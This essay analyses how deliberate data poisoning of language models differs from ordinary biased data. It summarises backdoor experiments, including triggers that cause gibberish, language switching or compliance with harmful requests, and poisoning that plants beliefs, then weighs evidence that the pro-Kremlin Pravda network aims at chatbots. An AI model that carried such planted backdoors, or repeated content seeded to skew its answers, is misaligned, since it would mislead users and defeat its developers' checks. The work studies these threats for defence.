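# Where deliberate data poisoning shades into ordinary biased training data

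## What distinguishes poisoned data from biased data

Data poisoning is placing or altering training data to change how a model trained on it behaves. Biased training data departs systematically from a stated reference, such as the facts or a balanced range of views, whatever the cause. Both terms apply to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they learn from enormous amounts of text that other people wrote for their own reasons. Some of that text is slanted. A government may have paid for the slant, a newspaper's owner may have wanted it, or it may result from who writes on the web and in which languages.

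Many cases are easy to classify. A saboteur who slips corrupted files into a company's dataset has poisoned it, and a dataset with hardly any Swahili in it is biased. Harder cases have features of both. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin news in bulk, is one example because its articles might be meant for readers, chatbots or both. The distinction matters because poisoning and bias could produce the same wrong answer but call for different responses. A ministry that uses a chatbot to prepare briefings would respond quite differently to a foreign state's deliberate campaign than to thin coverage of some region.

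### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Most of what the parameters encode comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and after each batch adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false, so a claim that appears often and in many contexts becomes a probable continuation even if it is false.

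Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. It turns a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Developers often call the whole phase after pretraining "post-training", which also includes methods that reward the answers people prefer.

Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a document collection and gives the model the pages it finds along with the question. A page stops influencing answers once it is gone from the search index, whereas a claim learned in pretraining stays until further training weakens it.

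*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 100-2, lists control over training data and control over the resources a system takes in while running as separate attacker capabilities. It classes data poisoning under the first. A single slanted web page can influence a chatbot by either route, since a crawler may copy it into a training set and a search engine may later return it to the running system. Someone who sees the chatbot repeat the page's claim cannot tell from the answer alone which of these happened.

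### A definition about purpose and a definition about departure

The same taxonomy defines a poisoning attack as an adversary's interference with a model during training, and data poisoning as a poisoning attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data. These entries do not use the word "intent", but they imply it by requiring an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their scope. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), includes intent explicitly, defining poisoning as the deliberate injection of crafted samples into a model's training set "with the intent of manipulating its behavior".

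One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Another kind, targeted poisoning, changes a model's output on a small set of chosen inputs, which need not contain anything odd.

In a March 2022 publication on bias in AI, NIST describes statistical bias as an effect that systematically distorts a result, making it unrepresentative. Random error can distort any one result but balances out on average. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines bias more broadly as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. It defines statistical bias as a consistent offset from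 the true value.

None of these definitions mentions intent. NIST says bias can enter a system "purposefully or inadvertently", and ISO/IEC gives examples of both. A broken sensor can bias a dataset without any human prejudice. A developer can also deliberately bias a hiring system towards one gender to offset the historical underrepresentation that the data reflects.

A dataset can be both poisoned and biased. Calling it poisoned is a claim about somebody's aims, whereas calling it biased is a comparison with a reference, which anyone who has the data and the reference can make. For example, a printer company might publish thousands of accurate pages about its own products so that future models will recommend them. The pages are unbiased when measured against the facts but biased when measured against even coverage of the printer market. In either case, the company has set out to poison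 the data, because it placed the pages to change what models say. Calling training data biased is therefore not very informative without specifying the reference.

### Five questions

An accusation of poisoning usually bundles several claims together, and they can come apart. Of any particular case one can ask:

1. Did anyone intend to influence something by publishing or altering the text?
2. Did they aim at models or at human readers?
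3. Did they conceal what they were doing?
4. Did the text reach a model's training data?
5. Did the model's behaviour change because of it?

Data poisoning in the full sense requires that someone placed text in order to change a model's behaviour and that the text was used in training. It does not require concealment, so a company that openly sells campaigns to shift chatbots' answers meets the definition if its pages enter a training set, whether or not the campaign is ethical. Such text counts as poisoning even if it has no measurable effect on the model, but if a filter removes it before training, the poisoning was only attempted.

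Ordinary propaganda is plainly intended to persuade people. If a web crawler collects it for a training set, the data is politically biased rather than poisoned, because the publisher wasn't trying to alter a model. The distinction is less clear if the publisher later learns that chatbots repeat its articles and doubles its output, since it then knows the articles reach models as well as readers and may intend to influence both.

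Each question also requires different evidence. Contracts, instructions and testimony bear on intent and target, as do website features that make little sense for human visitors. Ownership records bear on concealment. In principle, one can check whether the text reached training by inspecting the training data, but few commercial developers publish theirs, and a dataset's contents can change after it is compiled. Vassilev and colleagues note that some datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a lapsed domain on the list can replace what later downloaders receive. Testing a model shows how it behaves now, but showing that particular documents caused that behaviour requires a comparison with a model trained without them, which hardly ever exists outside a laboratory.

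### What the data can show about intent

Some notation helps here. Let P be the distribution of text that a developer would have collected anyway, and let Q be the distribution of text that a suspected source adds. If the source supplies a share ε of the total, the training data follows the mixture

(1−ε)P + εQ.

The developer trains on S, the sample of documents actually collected from this mixture, including any used for fine-tuning. Researchers who study poisoning routinely describe training data this way. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave their hypothetical attacker a "poisoning budget" ε of 0.1%, or a billion tokens in every trillion.

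The formula also applies when Q does not come from an attacker. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, use the same kind of mixture to describe model collapse, the decline in quality that sets in when models train on the output of earlier models. In their mixture, the training data is (1−λ) parts human text and λ parts synthetic text. They distinguish collapse from poisoning by cause, since collapse generally comes from drift in the data and poisoning from deliberate manipulation.

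In learning theory, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) draws a finer distinction, between poisoning and noise, based on the powers of whoever corrupts the data. The paper considers a learner that must sort items into two classes from labelled examples, some of which are corrupt. A poisoner chooses which examples to target, within a budget fixed in advance. Noise has no budget, and chance determines whether each clean example can be corrupted as it is generated.

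On this account, malice alone does not make corruption poisoning, since one of the chapter's noise models includes an adversary who chooses how to corrupt examples but not which ones. The harm to the learner depends greatly on what the corrupter can do. If labels are flipped at random, the better rule still scores better on average, and enough data will reveal it even when the share of flipped labels is close to half. An adversary who can replace whole examples, even at randomly chosen points, can defeat any learner with a corruption rate just below the error rate the learner is willing to accept. Diochnos shows that a poisoner who can corrupt a fairly small share of the data can lead the standard learning method to a catastrophically bad rule.

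The chapter concerns classification, so its theorems do not transfer directly to chatbots. Its distinction between random noise and deliberate attack is still useful for slanted news, which fits neither category. The errors in slanted news lean one way, so they do not cancel out as random noise would. Its publishers may never have thought about training sets, in which case they had no attack budget and chose no targets. Slanted news is statistical bias, and enough of it can shift a model about as effectively as an attack could.

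Now suppose that an investigator wants to know whether a source meant to influence models. Write I for the source's intent and M for the finished model. If the source controls nothing but data, its intent can affect the model only by changing which documents are in S. The design of the model, the order of training and the random starting values are all in the developer's hands and have nothing to do with what the source wanted. Hence

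P(M | S, I) = P(M | S),

and from this, by Bayes' rule,

P(I | S, M) = P(I | S).

Once an investigator knows exactly what was in the training data, the model adds no evidence about intent. If propagandists wrote a set of documents with chatbots in mind, and sincere bloggers wrote an identical set, a developer who trained on either would get the same range of possible models. If one of those models repeats a false claim about a war, the repetition shows that the documents had an effect, but not why people wrote them. Evidence of purpose has to come from the documents themselves or from outside evidence such as plans, payments and timing.

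In practice the training set S is mostly unknown, so testing the model can help. If a chatbot reacts strangely to an otherwise meaningless phrase, its training data probably contained documents with that phrase, and such documents are suspicious. But this evidence is indirect, and on average a model can never be more informative about a source's intent than the documents it learned from.

Documents vary in how much evidence they give of their author's purpose. A page that pairs a nonsense phrase with gibberish has few innocent explanations, while a page of partisan news has many. Diochnos works through a proof whose logic applies here. Suppose a learner must get its error below 10%, and two candidate rules agree on a common item that makes up 90% of the clean data but disagree on a rare item that makes up the rest. An adversary who can corrupt about 9% of the examples can show the rare item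 with the wrong label exactly as often as the learner sees it with the right one. The learner then receives the same stream of examples whichever rule is true, so more data will not help it tell the rules apart. An inquiry into poisoning tries to identify an author's purpose rather than a correct rule, but it faces the same limit. If two histories would have produced the same documents, studying the documents more closely cannot decide between them.

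The argument fails when the suspect also runs the training. A company that trains its own model decides which sources to filter out, how heavily to weight the rest, what to use for fine-tuning, which answers to reward and which finished version to release. Its intent can therefore affect the model without passing through the data, so P(M | S, I) need no longer equal P(M | S), and behaviour that the data cannot explain becomes some evidence about the company's aims. That evidence may be weak, because training also produces odd behaviour by accident. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, model poisoning, for interference with the training process or the parameters. If an investigator obtained the complete record of training, including code and decisions, the model would again add no evidence about intent beyond that record.

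### The 250-document experiment

Poisoning is clearest when the people doing it say so and control everything else. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest such experiment on pretraining up to that time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier work had assumed a fixed percentage, which was reassuring because even a small percentage of a very large dataset is an impractical amount of text to plant.

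The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set. These documents paired a trigger phrase with meaningless text and were intended to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

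One hundred poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor's effect was measured by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 marked a noticeable breakdown, and by the end of training the increases exceeded 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model, but the results were much the same.

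Souly and colleagues then tested whether this was specific to gibberish. They resumed the training of an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of planted examples the model had trained on, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning, they planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to this attack's success if the number of planted examples stayed the same.

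The experiment has a definite answer to all five questions, which is rare. The researchers intended the change, aimed it at models, built a behaviour that stays hidden without its trigger, put the documents into training themselves and compared the results with normal output. The implications for real attacks are less certain. The backdoors were narrow and simple, and more complicated behaviours may need more data. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The researchers did not give the pretrained models the post-training that a commercial assistant undergoes, so the work does not demonstrate an attack from start to finish. Thirteen billion parameters is also small for a commercial system, and it is only a reasonable guess from the trend that the number of poisoned documents needed stays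 flat in much larger models.

### Planting an opinion is a different task

It would be easy to read this result as meaning that 250 web pages can change what a chatbot says about a war or an election. They probably cannot, and the mixture formula shows why. A language model learns what tends to follow a given context. What counts for a context c is therefore the planted share of the text in which c occurs:

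εQ(c) / [(1−ε)P(c) + εQ(c)].

Here P(c) and Q(c) are the frequencies of the context c in the clean text and in the planted text. If c is a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, P(c) is zero and the planted share is 100%, however small ε is. The model can then learn what follows that phrase only from the planted documents. Doubling the clean data doesn't change this, because the new text doesn't contain the phrase either.

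Suppose a million clean documents discuss a popular topic. If an attacker plants 250 more, they make up about 0.025% of the documents on that topic, and the share falls by half if the developer doubles the dataset with clean documents. To maintain a given share, the attacker has to increase the number of planted documents as fast as the web grows.

This is a simplification, because what a model learns in one context affects others. Even for triggers, the share alone cannot determine whether poisoning works. In the experiments, 100 planted documents made up 100% of the trigger's contexts and still failed, so there is a minimum count as well. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would help a fixed number of planted documents stay effective as models grow.

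Experiments on planting beliefs without a trigger had begun a year earlier. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tried four attacks, each poisoning 0.1% of the data. Three used triggers. The fourth planted conversations that always favoured one product over another, such as one of two printer brands, or a false answer to a factual comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas. The researchers tested the models on phrasings of each question that they had held back from training, and counted a success when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its rival. The shift survived post-training, and anyone who asked about the topic could encounter it without using a special phrase.

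The amount of poisoned data was large, though. A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, for at most a hundred comparisons. That is at least a million tokens for each planted belief, while the 250 documents in the later experiment came to about 420,000 tokens altogether. The researchers chose this amount, and less might have worked. Their gibberish attack, which did have a trigger, still persisted at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. That is fairly close to the later experiment's 420,000, given how much the two set-ups differ.

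In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) examined how much false text it takes to outweigh true text. They took pretrained models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued their pretraining on passages about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. Some passages stated the right answer and others a plausible wrong one. For each fact, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct and false answers. They also sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and unclear.

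When a tenth of the passages were false, the models favored the false answer in 5–9% of cases, and when half were false, they did so in 27–33%. The rate passed 55% only when at least nine tenths of the text was false. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly the same, so the models were switching from one answer to the other with little sign of growing doubt. These switches tended to happen suddenly after long periods of stability.

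These percentages are not comparable with the 0.00016% of the backdoor experiment, because the continued training contained only passages on the chosen items. A false share of 10% therefore means 10% of all the new text on the subject, which would take an enormous campaign on a much-discussed topic. The set-up also artificially favours the attacker, because a real update to a model would mix such passages with much other text.

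Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for concrete, frequently mentioned facts than for specialised ones, which does not fit well with the account above. If existing coverage simply protected an answer from change, one would expect the reverse, since the capital of France must have appeared far more often in the models' original training data than most specialised items. Perhaps familiar, simply worded facts are easier to overwrite. The experiment does not settle this, but the amount of competing text is evidently not the only factor in how easily new training changes a model's answer.

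In fine-tuning, where datasets are small, an attacker who doesn't use a trigger needs far fewer planted examples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) added 10 planted examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. The planted examples taught a model to insert a chosen year, animal, place or personal name into one kind of writing, such as poems composed from a title. In the configuration to which each model was most vulnerable, 11 of the 12 did so in more than 70% of their outputs. The average over all configurations was 38.8%. The chosen word appeared in unrelated tasks less than 0.5% of the time on average, and scores on standard tests barely changed.

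The ten planted examples were the only ones these models saw of the targeted task during fine-tuning, because the ordinary examples all came from 20 other tasks. In effect, the task itself served as the trigger, with a planted share of 100%. Sun and colleagues had another model score the planted answers for how naturally they read, kept the best, and describe the result as indistinguishable from benign examples. Someone who read such a dataset line by line would find some poems that mention Guatemala, but would have little reason to call any of them a deliberate attack.

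Stray names, printer brands and the size of Texas have little to do with politics. A planted view on a contested political question has to compete with thousands of outlets that cover it every day, but one on an obscure question may not face that competition. A data void is a topic on which little reliable material exists, such as a minor official's career or a rumour a few hours old. In a data void, P(c) is close to zero without anyone inventing a trigger, and a modest number of slanted pages can make up most of what a model has to learn from.

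## The Pravda network and the evidence of what it is for

The Pravda network is the best-known operation suspected of filling such voids. Its sites copy pro-Kremlin news, machine-translate it and post it around the clock. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth" and appears in many of the sites' addresses, but the network has no known link to the Russian news outlets of that name.

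VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes a network of 193 sites built over a decade. The oldest, from 2013, carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns, much of it about sport and festivals. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns. In June 2023 they opened five more, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English, for Western countries that supported Ukraine. Those five posted 152,464 articles in under three months, all copied from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites. The operators used translation software, which sometimes rendered the name of Catherine Colonna, then the French foreign minister, as "The Column". VIGINUM explained the network as propaganda for human readers, promoted through search engine optimisation, and did not mention language models.

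In a second report, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a web development company in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Archived copies of the older sites carry the company's logo and an email address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst confirmed the connection a year later. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports that TigerWeb's website shared a Google advertising code with some of the news sites. Shevchenko also worked in 2015 and 2016 for a state-owned company that built websites for the Russian-backed government of Crimea. The European Union sanctioned him and TigerWeb in 2025 for running the network, as DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) notes.

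Nobody has publicly established who pays for the Pravda network. VIGINUM thought TigerWeb might be working for a client it could not identify. It also saw technical similarities with Inforos, a group of sites that the United States attributes to Russian military intelligence, but could not prove a direct link.

The network did not slow down after it was exposed. By early 2025 it was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, with pages in Welsh, Basque and Catalan. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, counted 97 distinct sites and sampled ten of them for 48 hours each. From this sample it estimated that the network published about 20,000 articles every two days, or 3.6 million a year. That estimate was probably too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more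 than the ten sampled sites combined.

In April 2025, DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* counted more than 3.7 million articles. The news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti were the most frequent sources, with 136,000 and 99,000 articles. The state broadcaster RT accounted for 54,000, and a single French-language Telegram channel for nearly as many. The total passed 5 million in August 2025, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*, and stood at around 6 million that November.

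### Signs that the sites are built for machines

The idea that this text is intended for chatbots comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). It introduced the term "LLM grooming" for publishing large amounts of slanted content so that language models will learn or retrieve it. The American Sunlight Project gave this as one of three explanations that it said could all be true at once. The second is mass saturation, in which the operators try to make pro-Russian material so common that people, news sites and online encyclopedias keep running into it. The third is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe claims they have met before, which the network might exploit by making one story seem to come from many sources. The American Sunlight Project judged automated readers to be the most likely intended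 audience.

The American Sunlight Project bases its argument mainly on how badly the sites serve people. The site for the United States drew 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, pictures overlap, and scrolling sometimes fails. An article for readers in Taiwan spells BRICS as "BRIKS", as a machine translating from Russian would. RT's website has none of these problems, and the project reasons that propagandists who wanted readers would have fixed them.

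Neglect explains most of this evidence about as well. Low readership doesn't show that the operators weren't seeking readers, since plenty of people who want readers fail to get them. The sites did have some readers, and the five Western ones averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. The bad translations, broken pages and low readership also aren't independent clues, because any cheap, fully automated news site would probably have all three.

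One way to weigh such evidence is to ask how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. For evidence E,

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | aimed at models) / P(E | aimed at something else).

If both explanations predict E equally well, the fraction is 1 and the evidence changes nothing. The low readership and shoddy pages raise the fraction a little above 1, because an operator who cared about human visitors would have had some reason to fix these problems.

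It is hard to infer the network's purpose from its repetition. The same article often appears on dozens of its sites, and the operators added an English option to most of the non-English ones, which multiplied the English copies. This would help the network influence models if developers trained on everything they collected. But many developers, including Meta, remove duplicates first, and the American Sunlight Project concedes that outsiders don't know how thoroughly others do so. Someone who wanted to influence models and understood training pipelines well would vary the wording. Mass copying fits better with an attempt to fill search results, or with operators who hadn't thought much about how models are trained.

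The network is also easy to navigate for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and training sets. A website's robots.txt file tells crawlers which parts they may visit, and its sitemap lists the pages for them to fetch. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026, credits the network's setup of these two files with helping its articles get into a major web archive. But both files are standard for any site meant to appear on Google, and TigerWeb advertises its skill at getting clients to the top of search results, so the fraction here is close to 1. A robots.txt file that gave special access to AI companies' crawlers would be much stronger evidence that the network is aimed at AI, but DFRLab does not describe one.

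The American Sunlight Project's suggestion that the network may have been "custom-built" for language models is hard to accept, at least as an account of its origins. The group points out that the Pravda sites date from February 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, but the operators' method is much older. On a single day in December 2013 they registered 25 news sites at intervals of less than three minutes, and they were filling such sites with copied news long before chatbots mattered. In 2022 and 2023 they changed their choice of audience and their use of translation, and the war accounts for both changes. Several Western countries had banned RT and Sputnik, and VIGINUM regarded the network as another channel for the same stories.

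### What John Mark Dougan said

One piece of evidence is a statement by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia in 2016 and became a prolific producer of pro-Kremlin fabrications. At a roundtable in Moscow on 27 January 2025, he said that spreading Russia's version of events could "actually change worldwide AI". In his view, more diverse sources would amplify the effect and influence future AI. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the quotation in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

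This clearly states Dougan's intent, but none of the investigations of Pravda names him as one of its operators. He runs a separate network of about 300 websites, according to NewsGuard. His known tie to Pravda is indirect, in that its sites have republished his stories, including false claims that Volodymyr Zelensky enriched himself with American military aid. Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative* reports that the threat intelligence company Recorded Future believes Dougan probably coordinates CopyCop, an operation that mass-produces fake news with AI. The wider group of sites that VIGINUM identified has also amplified CopyCop material. Dougan denies working for the Russian government.

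He also complained that existing models had learned from Western media and called for training models from a Russian perspective, which could mean building Russian models rather than corrupting Western ones. Still, his remarks show that by January 2025 people in Moscow were discussing the idea in front of Russian officials. That makes it more plausible that TigerWeb, or whoever pays it, had thought of it too. But his remarks cannot explain why the company built five Western news sites in 2023.

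NewsGuard went further and wrote that it had "confirmed" that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots rather than human readers. Its new evidence was that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims, which is a sign of the claims' reach but cannot establish why TigerWeb published them. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. Four days after publishing its findings, it announced a service to protect AI companies' models from foreign influence operations (NewsGuard, 2025). DFRLab wrote in its 2026 audit that the network was "almost certainly" intended to shape the answers of certain models. Claims about the network's purpose have become much more confident since the American Sunlight Project's "may have been", but the public evidence for them has hardly changed.

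### Other reasons to publish millions of articles

Search ranking is the best-documented alternative. VIGINUM found that the French site did not show up for broad searches such as "France Ukraine", but could top Google's results for narrow queries about current events. In October 2023, for example, it came first for "leader palestine syndicate". A site that ranks well on obscure queries can influence people without attracting regular readers, because journalists and bloggers are among those who search for obscure things.

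Pravda articles also reach readers through other websites that link to them. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, found 919 websites outside the network that had linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) examined one page from each of the 303 English-language sites and found that 81% treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Those sites included *The Atlantic*, *Politico* and *Forbes*. The network's visitor statistics don't count people who read a Pravda claim on another site, so the figure of 955 visits a month understates its human audience.

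Wikipedia is another route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, across 44 languages. The Washington Post's *Russia seeds chatbots with lies* (2025) says that the Russian operation had such links inserted, probably with the help of contractors. That may be true of some links, but most pointed to the long-running Crimea-news site, and the 580 on the Ukrainian Wikipedia were concentrated in articles about the war, including detailed accounts of Russian losses. Ordinary editors who needed a local source seem more likely to have added those links than a Kremlin campaign.

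Some of the network's habits make sense only if its operators want a human audience. Its dozen working X accounts all followed one another, which raises their follower counts but doesn't help a crawler. One site for occupied Donetsk adopted a modern design in 2022 and introduced two named editors in 2024. From October 2023, 304 automated X accounts belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, shared links to six Pravda articles, presumably to get people to click on them.

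The network may also exist largely to satisfy whoever pays for it. If TigerWeb is a contractor, its client may judge it by the number of sites, languages and articles, which are easy to increase. This would explain why the network has a Basque site that, in early 2025, seemed to carry nothing specifically about the Basques, and why the operators kept expanding with so few readers. A contractor also benefits from appearing influential, and a Western report that it has infected the world's chatbots would impress a client more than anything it could write itself. This explanation is conjecture, since no contract or budget is public, but it doesn't require the operators to know anything about AI, and it predicts nearly everything that investigators have observed. Older sites in the network also carried Google advertising code, so advertising may once have brought in some money.

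The network's purpose may have changed since it began. Since early 2025 the operators have almost certainly seen the news that chatbots cite them, and they have kept publishing. The published totals imply roughly 12,000 new articles a day between April and August 2025 and 7,000 to 9,000 a day from then until November. These crude figures show no sign of a surge in response to the publicity. The operators very likely write for machines in the sense that they want search engines to find their pages. They probably now also hope to influence language models, though nobody has produced a document or a witness to prove it. That hope is unlikely to be why they started the network.

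### What reached the training data

For its audit, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many training datasets are built, to see whether the articles might be reaching models. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl's software had come to rate the site more highly. Part of the increase may also reflect a change of address, because the network was gathering its sites under a single domain in the autumn of 2024.

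Forty thousand pages is about 0.002% of the roughly two billion in each monthly release of Common Crawl, and less than a sixth of what the English site had already published by April 2025. Pages in Common Crawl also don't necessarily end up in a model's training data, because developers filter what they take from the archive.

To see what had got through, DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not trained as an assistant. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. If a model reproduces the rest nearly word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. Failure is less informative, since a model may have trained on an article without memorising it.

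An RT article from January 2023 passed this test. It promoted the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost verbatim. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, which probably helped the model memorize it. This is solid evidence that Russian state propaganda entered the training data of a leading open model, but it isn't evidence of poisoning, because RT published the piece under its own name for its own large readership. The test also measured only whether the model had memorized the article, and a model that can recite it may still say, when asked, that the laboratories do not exist.

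Doppelgänger was less successful. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from its news site, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the pages may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorize their wording.

Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of linked Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through sites posing as independent news outlets. Many of their pages load the article text with JavaScript, which runs in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl saves the page as the server first sends it, without running the script. The pages that DFRLab checked in the archive were missing the article text, and the model could not reproduce their articles. Press releases on the same sites were in plain HTML, and the model could reproduce some material of this kind. It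 recited a release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War, and the phone number of a company that had placed an announcement. It is uncertain whether the CGTN release reached the model through these sites, because the commercial service PR Newswire also carried it.

There is no result for Pravda itself. DFRLab used Llama 3.1, whose training data ends in December 2023, when the network's Western sites were six months old and Common Crawl had captured very few of their pages. It chose the model because large base models are seldom public, and acknowledges that it could not evaluate how much Pravda text models have memorised. A proper test would need a large base model with a cutoff in late 2025 or later. Showing any effect on the model's answers would also require a similar model trained without the network's pages.

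### Whether 250 articles would be enough

DFRLab nevertheless warns that this much propaganda in Common Crawl "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues as support. Pravda's 40,000 pages are 160 times that number, so the danger seems obvious.

The comparison does not work, because the 250 documents relied on a trigger phrase with no competing text, whereas Pravda's articles about the war compete with everything else written about it. Even if all 40,000 were about the war and a developer kept every one, they would make up a tenth of the English text on the subject only if there were no more than 360,000 other pages about it, and there must be far more. Even a tenth might have little effect, since models in the experiments by Churina and colleagues seldom preferred the false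 answer when that share of the text was false.

The warning is more convincing for stories that hardly anyone else covers. Suppose the network invents an incident and posts it in English on 60 of its sites, while 40 pages elsewhere debunk it. The false version then makes up 60% of the pages about the incident. If the developer removes duplicates, one Pravda page remains against 40 others, or about 2%. If nobody debunked the story, that page is the only one about it, although a single page may be too little for a model to learn from. The outcome depends mainly on the developer's filters and on whether anyone else wrote about the incident. Smaller languages are probably more exposed, as DFRLab suggests, because they have less other text to compete with the network's.

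DFRLab also says that once harmful content is in a model, the only remedy is to retrain it from scratch. But in the experiment it cites, further training on clean text weakened one of the planted backdoors, which suggests that a less drastic remedy may be possible. It is unknown whether this would work on a political slant.

Intent is a poor guide to success in these cases. The propaganda shown to have reached a model was an RT article with no sign of having been written for one. Glassbridge's disguised news sites failed because they used a modern web template. Pravda's operators probably want to reach language models by now, though this is an inference. Their plain, badly made pages happen to be the kind that Common Crawl can read.

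## Whether chatbots repeat Kremlin claims because of manipulation or gaps in coverage

Most studies of the Pravda network's influence measure how often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims when asked about them. In the March 2025 audit that made the network famous, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread, using three prompts for each story. The "innocent" prompt asked neutrally about the story, the "leading" prompt assumed it was true, and the "malign" prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

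Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, concluded nearly the opposite that October. They attributed chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to data voids, or gaps in coverage, and found little evidence that anyone had groomed the models. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

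Five of their questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were general, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five concerned details from Pravda stories that were too obscure for anyone to have debunked, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. The general questions produced no Pravda citations. All 34 citations appeared in answers to five of the other ten questions, 28 from Copilot and six from Grok.

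A chatbot's citations are evidently a poor measure of how often it endorses falsehoods. Gemini supported false claims at a rate of 13.5%, which works out to 14 of the 21 cases, even though it never cited Pravda and looks like the safest of the four chatbots by citations alone. It also came out "cleanest" in Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), in which Baltic journalists put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five free chatbots and found Kremlin-linked sources in the answers of four.

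### The dispute over NewsGuard's method

Alyukov and colleagues criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its audit's full prompts or coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation.

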